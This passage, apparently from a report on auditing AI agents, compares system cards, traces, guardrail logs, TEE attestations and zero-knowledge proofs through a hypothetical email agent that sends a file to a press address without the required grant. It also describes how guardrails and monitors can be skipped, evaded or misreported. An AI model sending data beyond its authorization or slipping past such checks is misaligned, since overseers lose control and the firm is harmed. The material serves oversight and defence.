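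Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the test was small and that independent replication would strengthen their case. They use the test to argue that a firm can check calls before they run, and keep good records of them, with little overhead. The test is much better evidence for that claim than for an estimate of how many attacks Aegis would stop in use.

### Allowed is not authorized

Even a guardrail that never missed an attack could have allowed the press email. A content check might scan the attachment, find no malware, personal data or abusive language, and let it through. The document might be fine to send to the lawyer but forbidden to send to a journalist, and its text doesn't show who may send it to whom. Nian and colleagues make a related point about training models to refuse, which is that the harm from an agent often lies in a gap between the authority an action uses and the authority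 the user granted, and the model can't detect that gap from the text it receives.

Researchers who test guardrails face the same difficulty. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* had to label which calls in a run were malicious, and some were ambiguous because they used the same function as a step in the user's own task. For example, whether a call to the mail tool is an attack can depend on what the user asked for.

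A confirmation step doesn't necessarily solve this. If the firm's guardrail holds outside mail until someone clicks in the chat window, the click on the press email satisfies the guardrail but not P-7. The guardrail's log may accurately show the email as allowed even though it broke the policy. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes design patterns for agents that use separate checks. The software first checks who is asking, then whether the action is within the permitted scope, and finally whether the input looks like an attempt at manipulation.

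### When a rule can enforce permission

Guardrails can check more than content. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design in which a gateway sends the agent, user, tool and arguments of each call to a policy engine, a program that evaluates written rules, and logs the decision. The email firm could use such an engine to enforce P-7 directly, with a rule that releases an email only if the authorization server holds a grant that satisfies the policy. An "allowed" entry in the log would then mean that the engine had found a valid grant, and would be good evidence that the email complied.

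The objection succeeds when the rule tests the permission itself and gets its facts from reliable sources. If the engine relies on the harness to report that a grant exists, a faulty harness can get any email approved. The engine should look up the grant on the authorization server and compare it with a hash of the outgoing file. It also needs accurate information about what each tool does. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that tool descriptions may omit side effects, so a tool described as saving a summary might also email it to everyone who shares the folder. ToolGuardian therefore also examines a tool's behavior and source code.

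Every route to the outside has to pass through the check, and an error has to stop the email. The record should include the facts the engine used and the version of the rule, so that the auditor can verify the verdict. Rules can change while an agent works. Progent, one of the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, requires approval before its policy can expand, and an auditor would want to see those approvals too.

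P-7 suits this approach because software can compare recipients, files, times and grants exactly. A policy that requires judging meaning would still need a classifier or a person, and either can be wrong.

A guardrail that blocks actions also needs to keep a record. Nian and colleagues point out that a blocked action needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and a person's decision to override a block needs a record of who made it. Aegis records much of this as it runs, storing the tool, arguments, result, time and decision in signed and chained entries. It identifies the session and the program that made the call, but only part of the chain of delegation behind the call.

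## Checking a cryptographic attestation

An auditor who reads a guardrail's log still has to trust the firm that ran the guardrail. The firm may have altered the code, or switched the check off and written the log entries afterward, and the auditor couldn't detect either from the firm's own signatures on the entries. A trusted execution environment (TEE) removes part of this need for trust, because the hardware measures the code it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the firm can't access.

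### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a procedure for finding out which program produced an output on a machine that the verifier can't inspect. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe it for a public program f, which takes an input x and a secret input s and returns an output r. In the email firm, x could be alvarez's request, s the firm's private instructions to the agent, and r the agent's reply. The evidence comes about in three steps:

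1. The TEE loads f and computes a hash of it, called the measurement m.
2. The program runs and computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r). This commitment ties the evidence to one request and one reply.
3. The program asks the TEE for an attestation document. The TEE puts m and d into the document and signs it. Certificates link the signing key to the company behind the platform, such as Amazon or Intel.

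The auditor needs the document, the request, the reply and the source code of f, and makes three checks:

| Check | How the auditor makes it | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Verify it with the key that the platform's owner publishes | Someone forged or altered the document |
| Measurement | Build f from its source code, hash it and compare the result with m | A different program ran |
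| Commitment | Hash the request and the reply and compare the result with d | The program handled a different request or gave a different reply |

The commitment check depends on the measurement check. The TEE signs whatever d the program supplies, so a program could be written to submit the hash of a reply it never produced. To rule this out, the auditor has to read the source code of f and confirm that it hashes the real request and reply. The measurement doesn't cover s, so the firm can keep its instructions secret, but it can also change them without the auditor noticing.

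Jin and colleagues generate a new attestation document for each request, whereas NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. A startup attestation shows an auditor what the machine loaded, but not whether a particular reply came from that machine. 0G (2026), which runs a network of computers that serve AI models, uses a signing key to link each reply to the attested machine. Software in the TEE creates a key pair at startup, the attestation covers the public key, and the service signs every response with the private key. The auditor can then check the attestation once and use the public key to verify any number of responses.

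A firm could also present an old attestation from when the machine ran different code. In Phala's *Private Inference*, a service that runs models in TEEs, the customer's software prevents this by sending a new random number with each attestation request. An auditor who arrives months later instead needs dated copies of past attestations, which some providers keep in public logs.

### Trusting the hardware and the program

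An auditor can trust the signature only as far as they trust the company responsible for the signing key. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU at manufacture, so an auditor has to trust its factory as well as its GPU design. Jin and colleagues ran their tests on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and trusted Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. They argue that a developer who rents Amazon's machines already depends on Amazon, so the design doesn't require trusting anyone new. This argument is good for the email firm, since Amazon has little reason to cover for it. If Amazon offered the same evidence about its own service, the audited company would be signing its own evidence. Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to defeat the hardware's protection.

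The auditor also has to trust or review the measured program. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two security incidents at companies that run models in TEEs, both made public in November 2026. In one, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. In the other, the TEE worked as designed, but an attacker exploited flaws in the software inside it and ran malicious code. A measurement made when that software loaded would still have matched the published code.

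Few people review this software. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the code behind such services, so volunteers and small companies do most of the work. One company had reviewed dozens of the second provider's releases since July. In August it noticed that an internal control had no password, but it missed the two steps that the attacker later used. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a different flaw in another service's encryption. A matching measurement only identifies the code, so an auditor should also ask who has reviewed it.

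### Proof-of-Guardrail

Proof-of-Guardrail, by Jin and colleagues, uses attestation to address cases where a developer advertises a guardrail but skips it, misconfigures it or runs a modified version. Users can't check for this by reading the agent's code, because developers treat it as a trade secret. The measured program is a wrapper that contains an open-source guardrail and its settings. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent as the secret input. All the agent's inputs and outputs, which can include tool calls, pass through the wrapper. Anyone who receives a reply and its attestation document can make the three checks without the developer's help.

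The researchers built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs tools and talks to people on messaging services. In a demonstration on Telegram, users could ask the agent for its attestation in the chat. The tests used two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki extracts the factual claims from a reply and checks them by searching the web.

To test the checks, the researchers tampered with the system in three ways:

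| What they changed | Check that failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| A line of the guardrail's code | Measurement | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation document | Signature | 100 of 100 |
| The reply shown to the user | Commitment | 100 of 100 |

These results show that the software works as intended. Hashes and signatures are designed to detect exactly these changes, so the results don't show how hard it is to cheat in other ways.

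Running in the TEE added 25% to 38% to the time each step took:

| Step | Without TEE | With TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Agent's reply in the same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

Producing an attestation took about 0.1 seconds more, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are approximate. Jin and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for a chatbot.

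The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the agent. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to hold all of the guardrail's software in memory, including an operating system kernel. The difference is modest in absolute terms, since a 30-day month would cost about $138 instead of about $7.50, before any charges for the models.

### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

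On the test data, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages. The wrapper would let the other 46% through, and each could come with a valid attestation that the guardrail had run. Loki caught 81% of the false replies but also rejected 39% of the true ones. An honest developer with a perfect cryptographic proof could therefore still offer users rather weak protection.

A dishonest developer can study the guardrail and find outputs that get past it, because the guardrail has to be open source for users to verify the measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents a valid proof while misleading its users. The private agent might also attack the wrapper from inside the enclave, since the TEE never measured the agent. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not code. They warn against advertising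 proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety, and recommend that users ask for guardrails that the wider community has tested.

Both guardrail tests also relied on services outside the enclave. The agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard 3 ran on other companies' servers. The auditor can confirm from the wrapper's code which service it contacted, and the wrapper can verify that service's certificate, but the attestation doesn't cover the model that answered.

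The proof would still be useful to the email agent's auditor. A guardrail's log may show no blocked emails because the check never ran, and a valid attestation rules this out for the exchange it covers. However, the commitment covers only alvarez's request and the agent's final reply, which may just be "I have sent the summary". It doesn't cover the email itself, which went out through a tool call. The attestation would be evidence about the email only if the wrapper included the recipient and the attachment's hash in d. An email that bypassed the wrapper would have no attestation, so the auditor should check that each delivery in the mail gateway's log has one.

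### Tying a test result to a model

When a developer publishes an evaluation, outsiders usually have to take its word for which model, test code and questions produced the score. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the evaluation itself in a TEE:

1. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the TEE can read them. The developer can't train the model on the questions, and the auditor can't copy the model.
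2. The TEE hashes the model, the test code and the questions, then runs the test in a sandbox.
3. The TEE publishes an overall result in a public log, with an attestation that binds the result to the three hashes.
4. When the developer later offers the model to users, a TEE fetches this attestation and hashes the model that the developer loads. If the hashes differ, it stops.
5. Each user receives a reply with an attestation that links the model, the test result, the prompt and the reply.

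This would settle two questions that a system card leaves open. A developer couldn't publish one version's score under another version's name, even by mistake, and a customer could confirm that the model answering in March was the one tested. Attestation would not improve the test itself. If OpenAI had attested Astra's 1.4% rate of unauthorized messages, the figure would still come from adversarial tasks rather than the firm's mail. A developer could also run many attested tests and advertise the best result, so the auditor should search the log for the other tests.

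Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so the researchers quantized the model, storing its weights with less precision. The quantized model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for a more precise version run on a GPU with a different context size. The design can attest that one model is a quantized version of another, but this doesn't show that both would get the same score.

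The prototype was also slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens (pieces of words) per second, while the GPU produced 202. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor without one, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's introduction is for the processor without an enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with TEE support could cut the overhead to as little as fivefold, and newer hardware may do better. NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell GPUs keep up to 98% of their normal performance with the protection on, and that up to eight can work together. The 98% figure is the vendor's best case. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source framework for serving models on Intel and NVIDIA TEEs. The framework's own steps add less than 10% to the GPU's computing time per request,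 not counting overhead from the TEE hardware.

Someone who distrusts one hardware maker could ask for the same test to be run on several makers' TEEs. This would make a false result harder to produce, but a single broken TEE would be enough to leak the model or the questions.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a zero-knowledge proof, an auditor doesn't have to trust a hardware maker. The provider proves that a calculation produced a certain output while keeping the model's weights secret, and anyone can check the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main steps:

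1. The provider computes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that it can't later match to different weights.
2. It rewrites the model's calculation as equations over a finite field, for example the whole numbers modulo a prime. Functions that are hard to express this way become lookups in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
3. It runs the model and proves that it knows values that satisfy every equation for the committed weights, the input and the output.
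4. The verifier checks the proof, which takes from milliseconds to seconds.

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every entry in the resulting matrix is a sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover prove the total of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a simple polynomial that must be consistent with the previous round. A sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds, and a prover who claims a false total will almost certainly be caught.

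A valid proof establishes that the committed weights produced the output, but those weights might not belong to the advertised model. A provider could sell access to one model, run a cheaper one and commit to the cheaper model's weights, and every proof would verify. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) therefore requires the verifier to check the commitment against the announced model. If the weights are public, the auditor can compute the commitment independently. If they are secret, someone with access has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model the developer tested and described. A TEE running an attestable audit could do this, but the auditor would then have to trust the hardware again.

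The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to generate the commitment. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer at that speed would take about 18 days. The estimate assumes a separate proof for each new token, but the 803-second pass processed 2,048 input tokens at once, and newer systems can prove a whole generated answer together.

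Xia and colleagues collected the speeds that developers had reported by November 2026:

| System | Model | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per pass | Server without a GPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.30 seconds per generated token | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute | Server without a GPU |
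| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second | One H100 GPU |

The systems differ in hardware, security level and numerical precision, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. The Attestable figure comes from a vendor's blog post that wasn't peer reviewed. If it is correct, zero-knowledge proofs are already fast enough for some commercial use. But the claimed speed is about 18 times DeepProve's best, on a model 250 times as large, so an auditor should want an independent test before relying on it.

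Wang's results are more typical of the published research. Proving one transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model, at a sixth of GPT-2's width took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. Wang projects that proving all 12 blocks at full width would take about 14 minutes with one GPU, or two minutes with 12. Wang recommends the method for important decisions that can wait a few minutes, for later audits and for spot checks.

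Even a fast proof would cover only the model's calculation. At the email firm, it could establish that the model output a request to send a document to the lawyer, but the harness could still have sent the document to the press.

### DiFR, a cheaper statistical check

An auditor with a trusted copy of a model can't reliably verify an answer just by rerunning the request and comparing the results, because the same model often gives different answers to the same input. This happens because small rounding errors vary with the hardware and how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to one prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token.

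DiFR (divergence from reference) allows for these errors. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence, so a provider and an auditor with the same seed will add the same noise. For a token i with score ℓᵢ and noise gᵢ, the total is:

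zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

T is the temperature, a setting for how random the output should be. The auditor gives the trusted copy both the prompt and the provider's answer, and calculates for each token:

divergence = highest total − total of the token the provider returned

Suppose the auditor's totals for the next word are 9.1 for "lawyer", 9.0 for "counsel" and 4.0 for "press". If the provider returned "lawyer", the divergence is zero. "Counsel" would give 0.1, which rounding errors could explain, and "press" would give 5.1, which is probably too large for rounding errors to explain. The auditor caps very large values, averages the results over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

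In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method, Token-DiFR, detected a model quantized to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen batch from the altered model scores higher than one from the unaltered model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The provider does no extra work, and the auditor's check runs faster than the original generation because the trusted copy can process the whole answer at once.

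A variant called Activation-DiFR compares compressed samples of the model's internal values. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantization equally well, but the provider has to send extra data. It also can't detect whether the provider chose the tokens honestly, because a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model, and send the resulting internal values.

Token-DiFR has limits too. With one Qwen model, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect when the provider and verifier used different GPUs. The result is statistical, so a provider that cheated on a single reply would probably go undetected. The auditor also needs a trusted copy of the model, which the email firm's auditor can't get for Astra without OpenAI's help.

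An auditor can already check hosted models whose weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues checked several companies that host Llama 3.1 by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a shared seed. Such checks are relevant to agents because hosting can change how a model uses tools. When the developer of Kimi K2 compared tool calls from companies hosting it with those from a reference version, some companies' calls reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

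### What model services offer

Few customers can get any of this evidence from the largest model services. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) examined four of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. Its findings are based on the companies' documentation as of May 22.

| Evidence | Offered through the model service? | Ansari's view of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation of model calls | No, although Google and Amazon offer TEEs separately | About 2 to 3 years |
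| Zero-knowledge proofs | No | About 5 to 10 years |
| A certificate tying each output to its input, model and TEE | No | About 5 to 10 years |
| Signed reasoning or tool calls | By Anthropic and Google | Available |

The signatures from Anthropic and Google let each company's own servers recognize reasoning that its model wrote earlier in a conversation, but auditors and other outsiders can't use them to verify where a tool call came from. A second person who re-rated some of Ansari's entries put this one a step below its original readiness rating.

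Ansari attributes the lack of TEE attestation to the companies' product decisions, since the technology already exists. Later developments support this. On September 16, Cohere added TEE protection to Model Vault, its AI service for businesses. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. OpenAI introduced Private Inference, which uses attested TEEs, on September 29. On November 25, it announced that a small group of business customers was testing the service, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI had not yet disclosed the technical design, price or launch date, according to IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*.

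Some services outside Ansari's sample already offer attestation, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which sell access to models in TEEs. Phala also returns a signed receipt with its responses. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass daily through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many model providers. Apple, Google and Meta also run private AI clouds on similar principles, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*.

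Companies sell these services mainly as a way to keep data private, and that privacy can make an audit harder. Dai and colleagues could compare their ledger with the model provider's copies of each call. A provider that can't read its customers' prompts has no readable copies to offer, so a firm that switches to private inference should keep signed receipts or another independent record.

### Which of the six questions attestations answer

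Attestations give their strongest evidence about which system ran, but only for the part they cover. Proof-of-Guardrail covers the wrapper and its guardrail, but not the agent's instructions or the outside model. A zero-knowledge proof covers the model and leaves out the harness. An auditor can learn what the agent did, and in what context, only as far as the measured program commits to those details. Signatures protect the evidence from later changes, but the auditor needs another source to find actions that were never attested.

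An auditor can't tell from a valid signature whether the firm's policy permitted an email or who authorized it. A TEE would produce an equally valid attestation for a program that enforced P-7 and for one that sent any email the model generated.

The measured code could check permission itself. Before sending an email, the wrapper could look up the grant on the authorization server, as a policy engine enforcing P-7 would, and then include the grant number, the policy version and the details of the email in d. A valid attestation would then be good evidence that the email had a matching grant, if the code was sound and the server's response was genuine. This wrapper would not have sent the press email, because it had no grant.

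## One claim put to all four artifacts

The press email went out, so no check on grants blocked it. An auditor has to judge that email, and the firm's claim about all its March emails, from the existing records.

### Setting up the claim

Before opening any log, Zhao fills in a worksheet with the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires each of these emails to have a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count.

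The worksheet also fixes where each record comes from:

| Record | Who writes it | Who gives it to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | The agent | The operator |
| Log of grants | The authorization server | The firm's identity team |
| Log of deliveries | The mail gateway | The firm's IT department |

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could have rewritten the whole chain. The gateway's log is the evidence of coverage, because in this setting every external email has to pass through the gateway.

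Zhao didn't run an agent, so the case can't show how often real audits would reach each verdict. Nobody has tested the method yet. Zhao suggests planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields and logs, and counting how often auditors still reach the right verdict.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao gives the auditor five sets of evidence, each with its own finding:

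| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration only | March claim undecidable | A configuration contains no emails |
| Email tx-19: three logs agree | This email complied | The server recorded an earlier approval for the same recipient and file |
| Email tx-23: a click in the chat, no grant | This email broke P-7, so the March claim is contradicted | A click isn't a grant, and the server's complete log has none |
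| Email tx-31: the server's log is lost | Undecidable for this email | A grant may have existed |
| A fourth email, missing from the agent's signed log | Undecidable for this email | The gateway shows which account sent it, but people share that account |

**Configuration only.** Besides the unrestricted mail tool, the configuration includes an approval step. A firm might offer that step as proof that people approve the agent's emails, but it shows only that the firm planned for approvals.

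**Three records agree.** Email tx-19 went to the outside lawyer on March 4 under a grant that alvarez had approved. The hash that the gateway computed matches the one in the grant, the grant's signature verifies, and the grant was valid when the email was sent. The agent's log also names the grant, but the auditor doesn't need to rely on that log to link the email to the grant.

**A confirmation without a grant.** Email tx-23 is the one to the press address. The agent's log records a click under alvarez's account at 15:40:05 but no grant linked to it. Zhao's reason for not counting the click comes from a draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues write in an earlier version of that draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), that confirmations in an agent's own interface are not authorization by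 themselves, and that the agent has to tie them to a grant that others can verify. For example, the authorization server could send a request to an app on alvarez's phone, so that the approval never passes through the agent. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the existing protocol for this suits requests at the start of a task better than ones in the middle, so a firm may need to do some design work to use it.

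The rule that every email needs a grant comes from P-7, not the draft. To apply it, the auditor needs the server's log to be complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant. This period may begin well before March 6, because one grant can cover a batch of documents. The finding also doesn't rule out that alvarez wanted to send the email.

Email tx-31 went out during the hour for which the server's log is lost, and the agent's entry for it lists no grant. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, because a grant may have existed even though the surviving records don't show one.

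A fourth email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log, and, like tx-23, it has no grant on the server. It may not count against the claim, which covers only emails that the agent sent, because a person may have sent it from the shared account.

Zhao's worksheet ends with repairs. The agent should log a correlation ID for every email, the gateway should record which program sent each one, and someone outside the firm should hold a checkpoint of the agent's log. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivering an email, which would have stopped the press email rather than just documenting it.

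### Why one exception is enough

Zhao's Proposition 1 explains why tx-23 alone settles the March claim. Suppose a policy requires a grant for every action, and the records show an action in scope. If the log of grants is complete for the relevant period and contains no grant covering that action, then "contradicted" is the correct verdict in every possible history that fits the records.

In Zhao's model, logs contain only actions that took place, so the logged action must have happened. The grant can't have existed, because a complete log would contain it. At least one email therefore broke the rule, so the claim that every email followed it is false.

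Supporting the claim takes far more work. Suppose the gateway delivered 200 emails with attachments for the agent in March:

| | To contradict the claim | To support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the auditor has to settle | 1 | All 200 |
| What the log of grants has to provide | Completeness for the period that matters to that email | A valid grant for each email |
| Other routes out of the firm | Don't matter | The auditor has to rule them out |

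If the auditor had matched 199 emails to grants and the remaining email fell in the lost hour, the auditor couldn't determine whether the claim was true. But tx-23 contradicts the claim, regardless of what happened in the lost hour.

The proposition also explains why tx-23 and the fourth email get different findings when neither has a grant. The gateway shows that tx-23 was delivered, and the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. For the fourth email, the auditor has only the gateway's entry. If the harness had left tx-23 out of its log, that email would have been undecidable too, and nothing in the case would have contradicted the firm's claim. A firm can therefore benefit from a gap in its agent's log unless the gateway identifies the sending program, which is a strong argument for making that repair first.

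### What an approval has to name

Suppose the authorization server had recorded an approval from alvarez on March 6. Whether it covered the press email would depend on what it named:

| Approval in the server's log | What it would permit |
|---|---|
| "The agent may send email" | Any file to anyone |
| "The agent may email the outside lawyer" | Any file to the lawyer |
| "The agent may email the file with hash 9f2c… to the outside lawyer" | That file to the lawyer |

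With the broadest approval, the auditor would find that alvarez had permitted the agent to send email, which covers both the lawyer's email and the journalist's. Only the narrowest approval matches what P-7 requires.

Zhao's Corollary 2 generalizes this to any policy that requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the file. If even one action lacks such an approval in the independent records, no sound rule can return "supported". This happens when only the audited party recorded the approval, or when the independent record leaves out one of the argument values. The proof compares two histories in which the audited party's records are the same. In one, a person approved the email to this recipient with this file, and in the other, nobody did. The independent records don't contain the value that would distinguish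 the two histories, so the auditor can't support the claim, which is true only in the first.

Permissions limited to specific details already exist for other purposes. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, short-lived permissions that a service passes between its components. A token can be tied to a payment amount, so an attacker who steals it can't use it to make a larger payment. P-7 applies the same idea to a recipient and a file.

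A firm could instead adopt a looser policy that accepts a click in the chat. The press email would then no longer contradict the claim, but the auditor could never confirm or refute it, because only the agent's interface recorded the click.

Zhao argues that having a person approve every email one at a time may encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. Someone who clicks "approve" fifty times a day may stop reading the emails. With a single grant that lists ten documents for the lawyer, the person makes one decision, and the auditor can still check each email against the list.

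### Four flawless artifacts for one email

Zhao's case has no system card, guardrail log or attestation, so the following extension, which is not part of Zhao's paper, adds them. Suppose the auditor of tx-23 receives a system card, a trace, a guardrail log and an attestation, and knows that everything in them is true and nothing that belongs in them is missing. The auditor hasn't yet seen the authorization server's log.

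The system card describes the exact model the agent called and accurately reports how often that model sends unauthorized messages in difficult tests. The card gives the auditor a reason to look for an authorization rather than assume one, but it contains nothing about March 6.

The trace contains alvarez's request, the file the agent read, the model's call to the mail tool, the pause for confirmation, the click and the result. It establishes what the agent sent, to whom, and what happened just before. It also shows that the agent never referred to a grant. That doesn't determine whether the email complied, because P-7 requires a grant to exist but doesn't require the agent to mention it. As Zhao notes, compliance depends on whether the server holds a grant that covers the delivery.

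The guardrail log shows that a rule held the email until someone confirmed it, and that the check ran without an error and allowed the email after the click. The auditor can therefore rule out a crash or a bypass. But the rule tests only for a click and did not query the server about a grant, so its "allowed" result has no bearing on P-7.

The attestation covers the harness and guardrail code, and commits to the recipient, the attachment's hash and the guardrail's decision. The firm can't have run different code or invented the guardrail's entry afterward. The auditor learns nothing about conditions that the code didn't check.

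Together, the artifacts give an unusually full account of the email. They would also look exactly the same in two different histories:

| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At the authorization server | At noon, alvarez approved a grant for this recipient and file | Nobody approved a grant |
| System card | Describes the model | Same |
| Trace | Shows the click and mentions no grant | Same |
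| Guardrail log | Allowed after the click | Same |
| Attestation | Valid | Same |
| Did the email meet P-7? | Yes | No |

By Zhao's Lemma 1, a sound rule that receives the same records in both histories must return "undecidable". The auditor could settle the question from the server's log of grants, which is not one of the four artifacts.

This result depends on the guardrail's rule. If the guardrail had looked up the grant and logged what it found, its log would differ between the two histories. In History 2, it would also have blocked the email.

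### The six questions and the four artifacts

The same exercise can cover all six of an auditor's questions. The ratings below continue the extension and are judgments based on how each artifact works, not published scores. They apply to accurate, ordinary artifacts, including a guardrail that doesn't look up grants.

| Question | System card | Runtime trace | Guardrail log | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
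| Which system ran? | Partly: documents a model, not this run | Partly: names the model and build, but the harness writes the names | Partly: identifies the guardrail and its settings | Establishes, for the measured code only |
| What did it do? | No: predates the run | Establishes, for logged actions with their arguments | Partly: only the calls it checked | Partly: only details the code committed to |
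| In what context? | No: predates the run | Partly: often omits retries and refusals | Partly: shows blocks and holds | Partly: only steps the code committed to |
| Did that meet the policy? | No: doesn't cover the firm's policy | Partly: only if every required field is there | Partly: only if its rule matches the policy | No: proves that code ran, not that the policy allowed the result |
| Who authorized it and answers for it? | No: names no one at the firm | Partly: may show a click or a grant number | Partly: may show who confirmed or overrode | No: identifies code, not a person with authority |
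| Can the evidence be trusted? | Partly: dated copies expose edits, but the test records are private | Partly: a seal exposes later edits, not omissions | Partly: same limits as the trace | Establishes, for what it covers |
| Who holds it? | The developer, who publishes it | The firm or its agent platform | The firm or its guardrail vendor | The firm or its cloud provider, and anyone given a copy |

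None of the artifacts establishes whether the action met the policy or who authorized it. Combining the "partly" entries in those two rows doesn't help with tx-23, because the trace and the guardrail log both record the same click. The most detailed evidence about the email comes from the firm under audit or its suppliers, while the system card, which anyone can obtain, contains nothing about the email.

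### Could shared identifiers join the logs?

The auditor may not need a new kind of record. The three logs for tx-19 settled the question about that email because they recorded the same recipient and file. A firm could put a shared identifier on all its logs, guardrail entries and attestations so that an auditor could find and compare every record of an email. IDPro's *Assembly Required* similarly argues that the industry already has the standards it needs for agent identity but has yet to assemble them.

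*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, describes a design for audit records. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agent records its actions and any tasks it hands to other agents, and each outside service records the requests it receives. Every record contains a trace ID, shared by the whole task, and a parent ID that points to the event before it. An auditor collects all the records with one trace ID and follows the parent IDs back to the user's request.

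In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be canceled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

Joining records has already worked in practice. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents at a financial institution that helped check applicants' identities. The institution logged the agents' tool calls without the applicant's case number, so an auditor who started from a rejected application couldn't find out which documents and policy checks had led to the decision. The institution then required every tool call to carry the case number, and its internal auditors could rebuild the whole chain of calls from that number alone. This is a practitioner's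 account of one deployment, but it shows that a missing identifier can be all that prevents an auditor from tracing a decision.

The objection therefore holds in some cases, including tx-19, where the joined logs are enough and a new record would add little. This is because the recipient and the file appear in all three logs, the auditor knows which version of P-7 applies, the authorization server recorded the approval, and one firm controls all the systems and can make them use the same identifier. If any of these conditions fails, the join can fail too.

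### What breaks the join

Suppose the firm moves its agent to a hosted platform and its mail to an outside provider. Each company then has to accept the identifier, pass it on, and keep its records until an auditor asks for them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such trails coherent. At the email firm, that operator is the audited party or its vendor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses a system that anchors several organizations' records to a shared ledger so that no single party has custody of them, but finds that it doesn't solve the problem of correlating the records.

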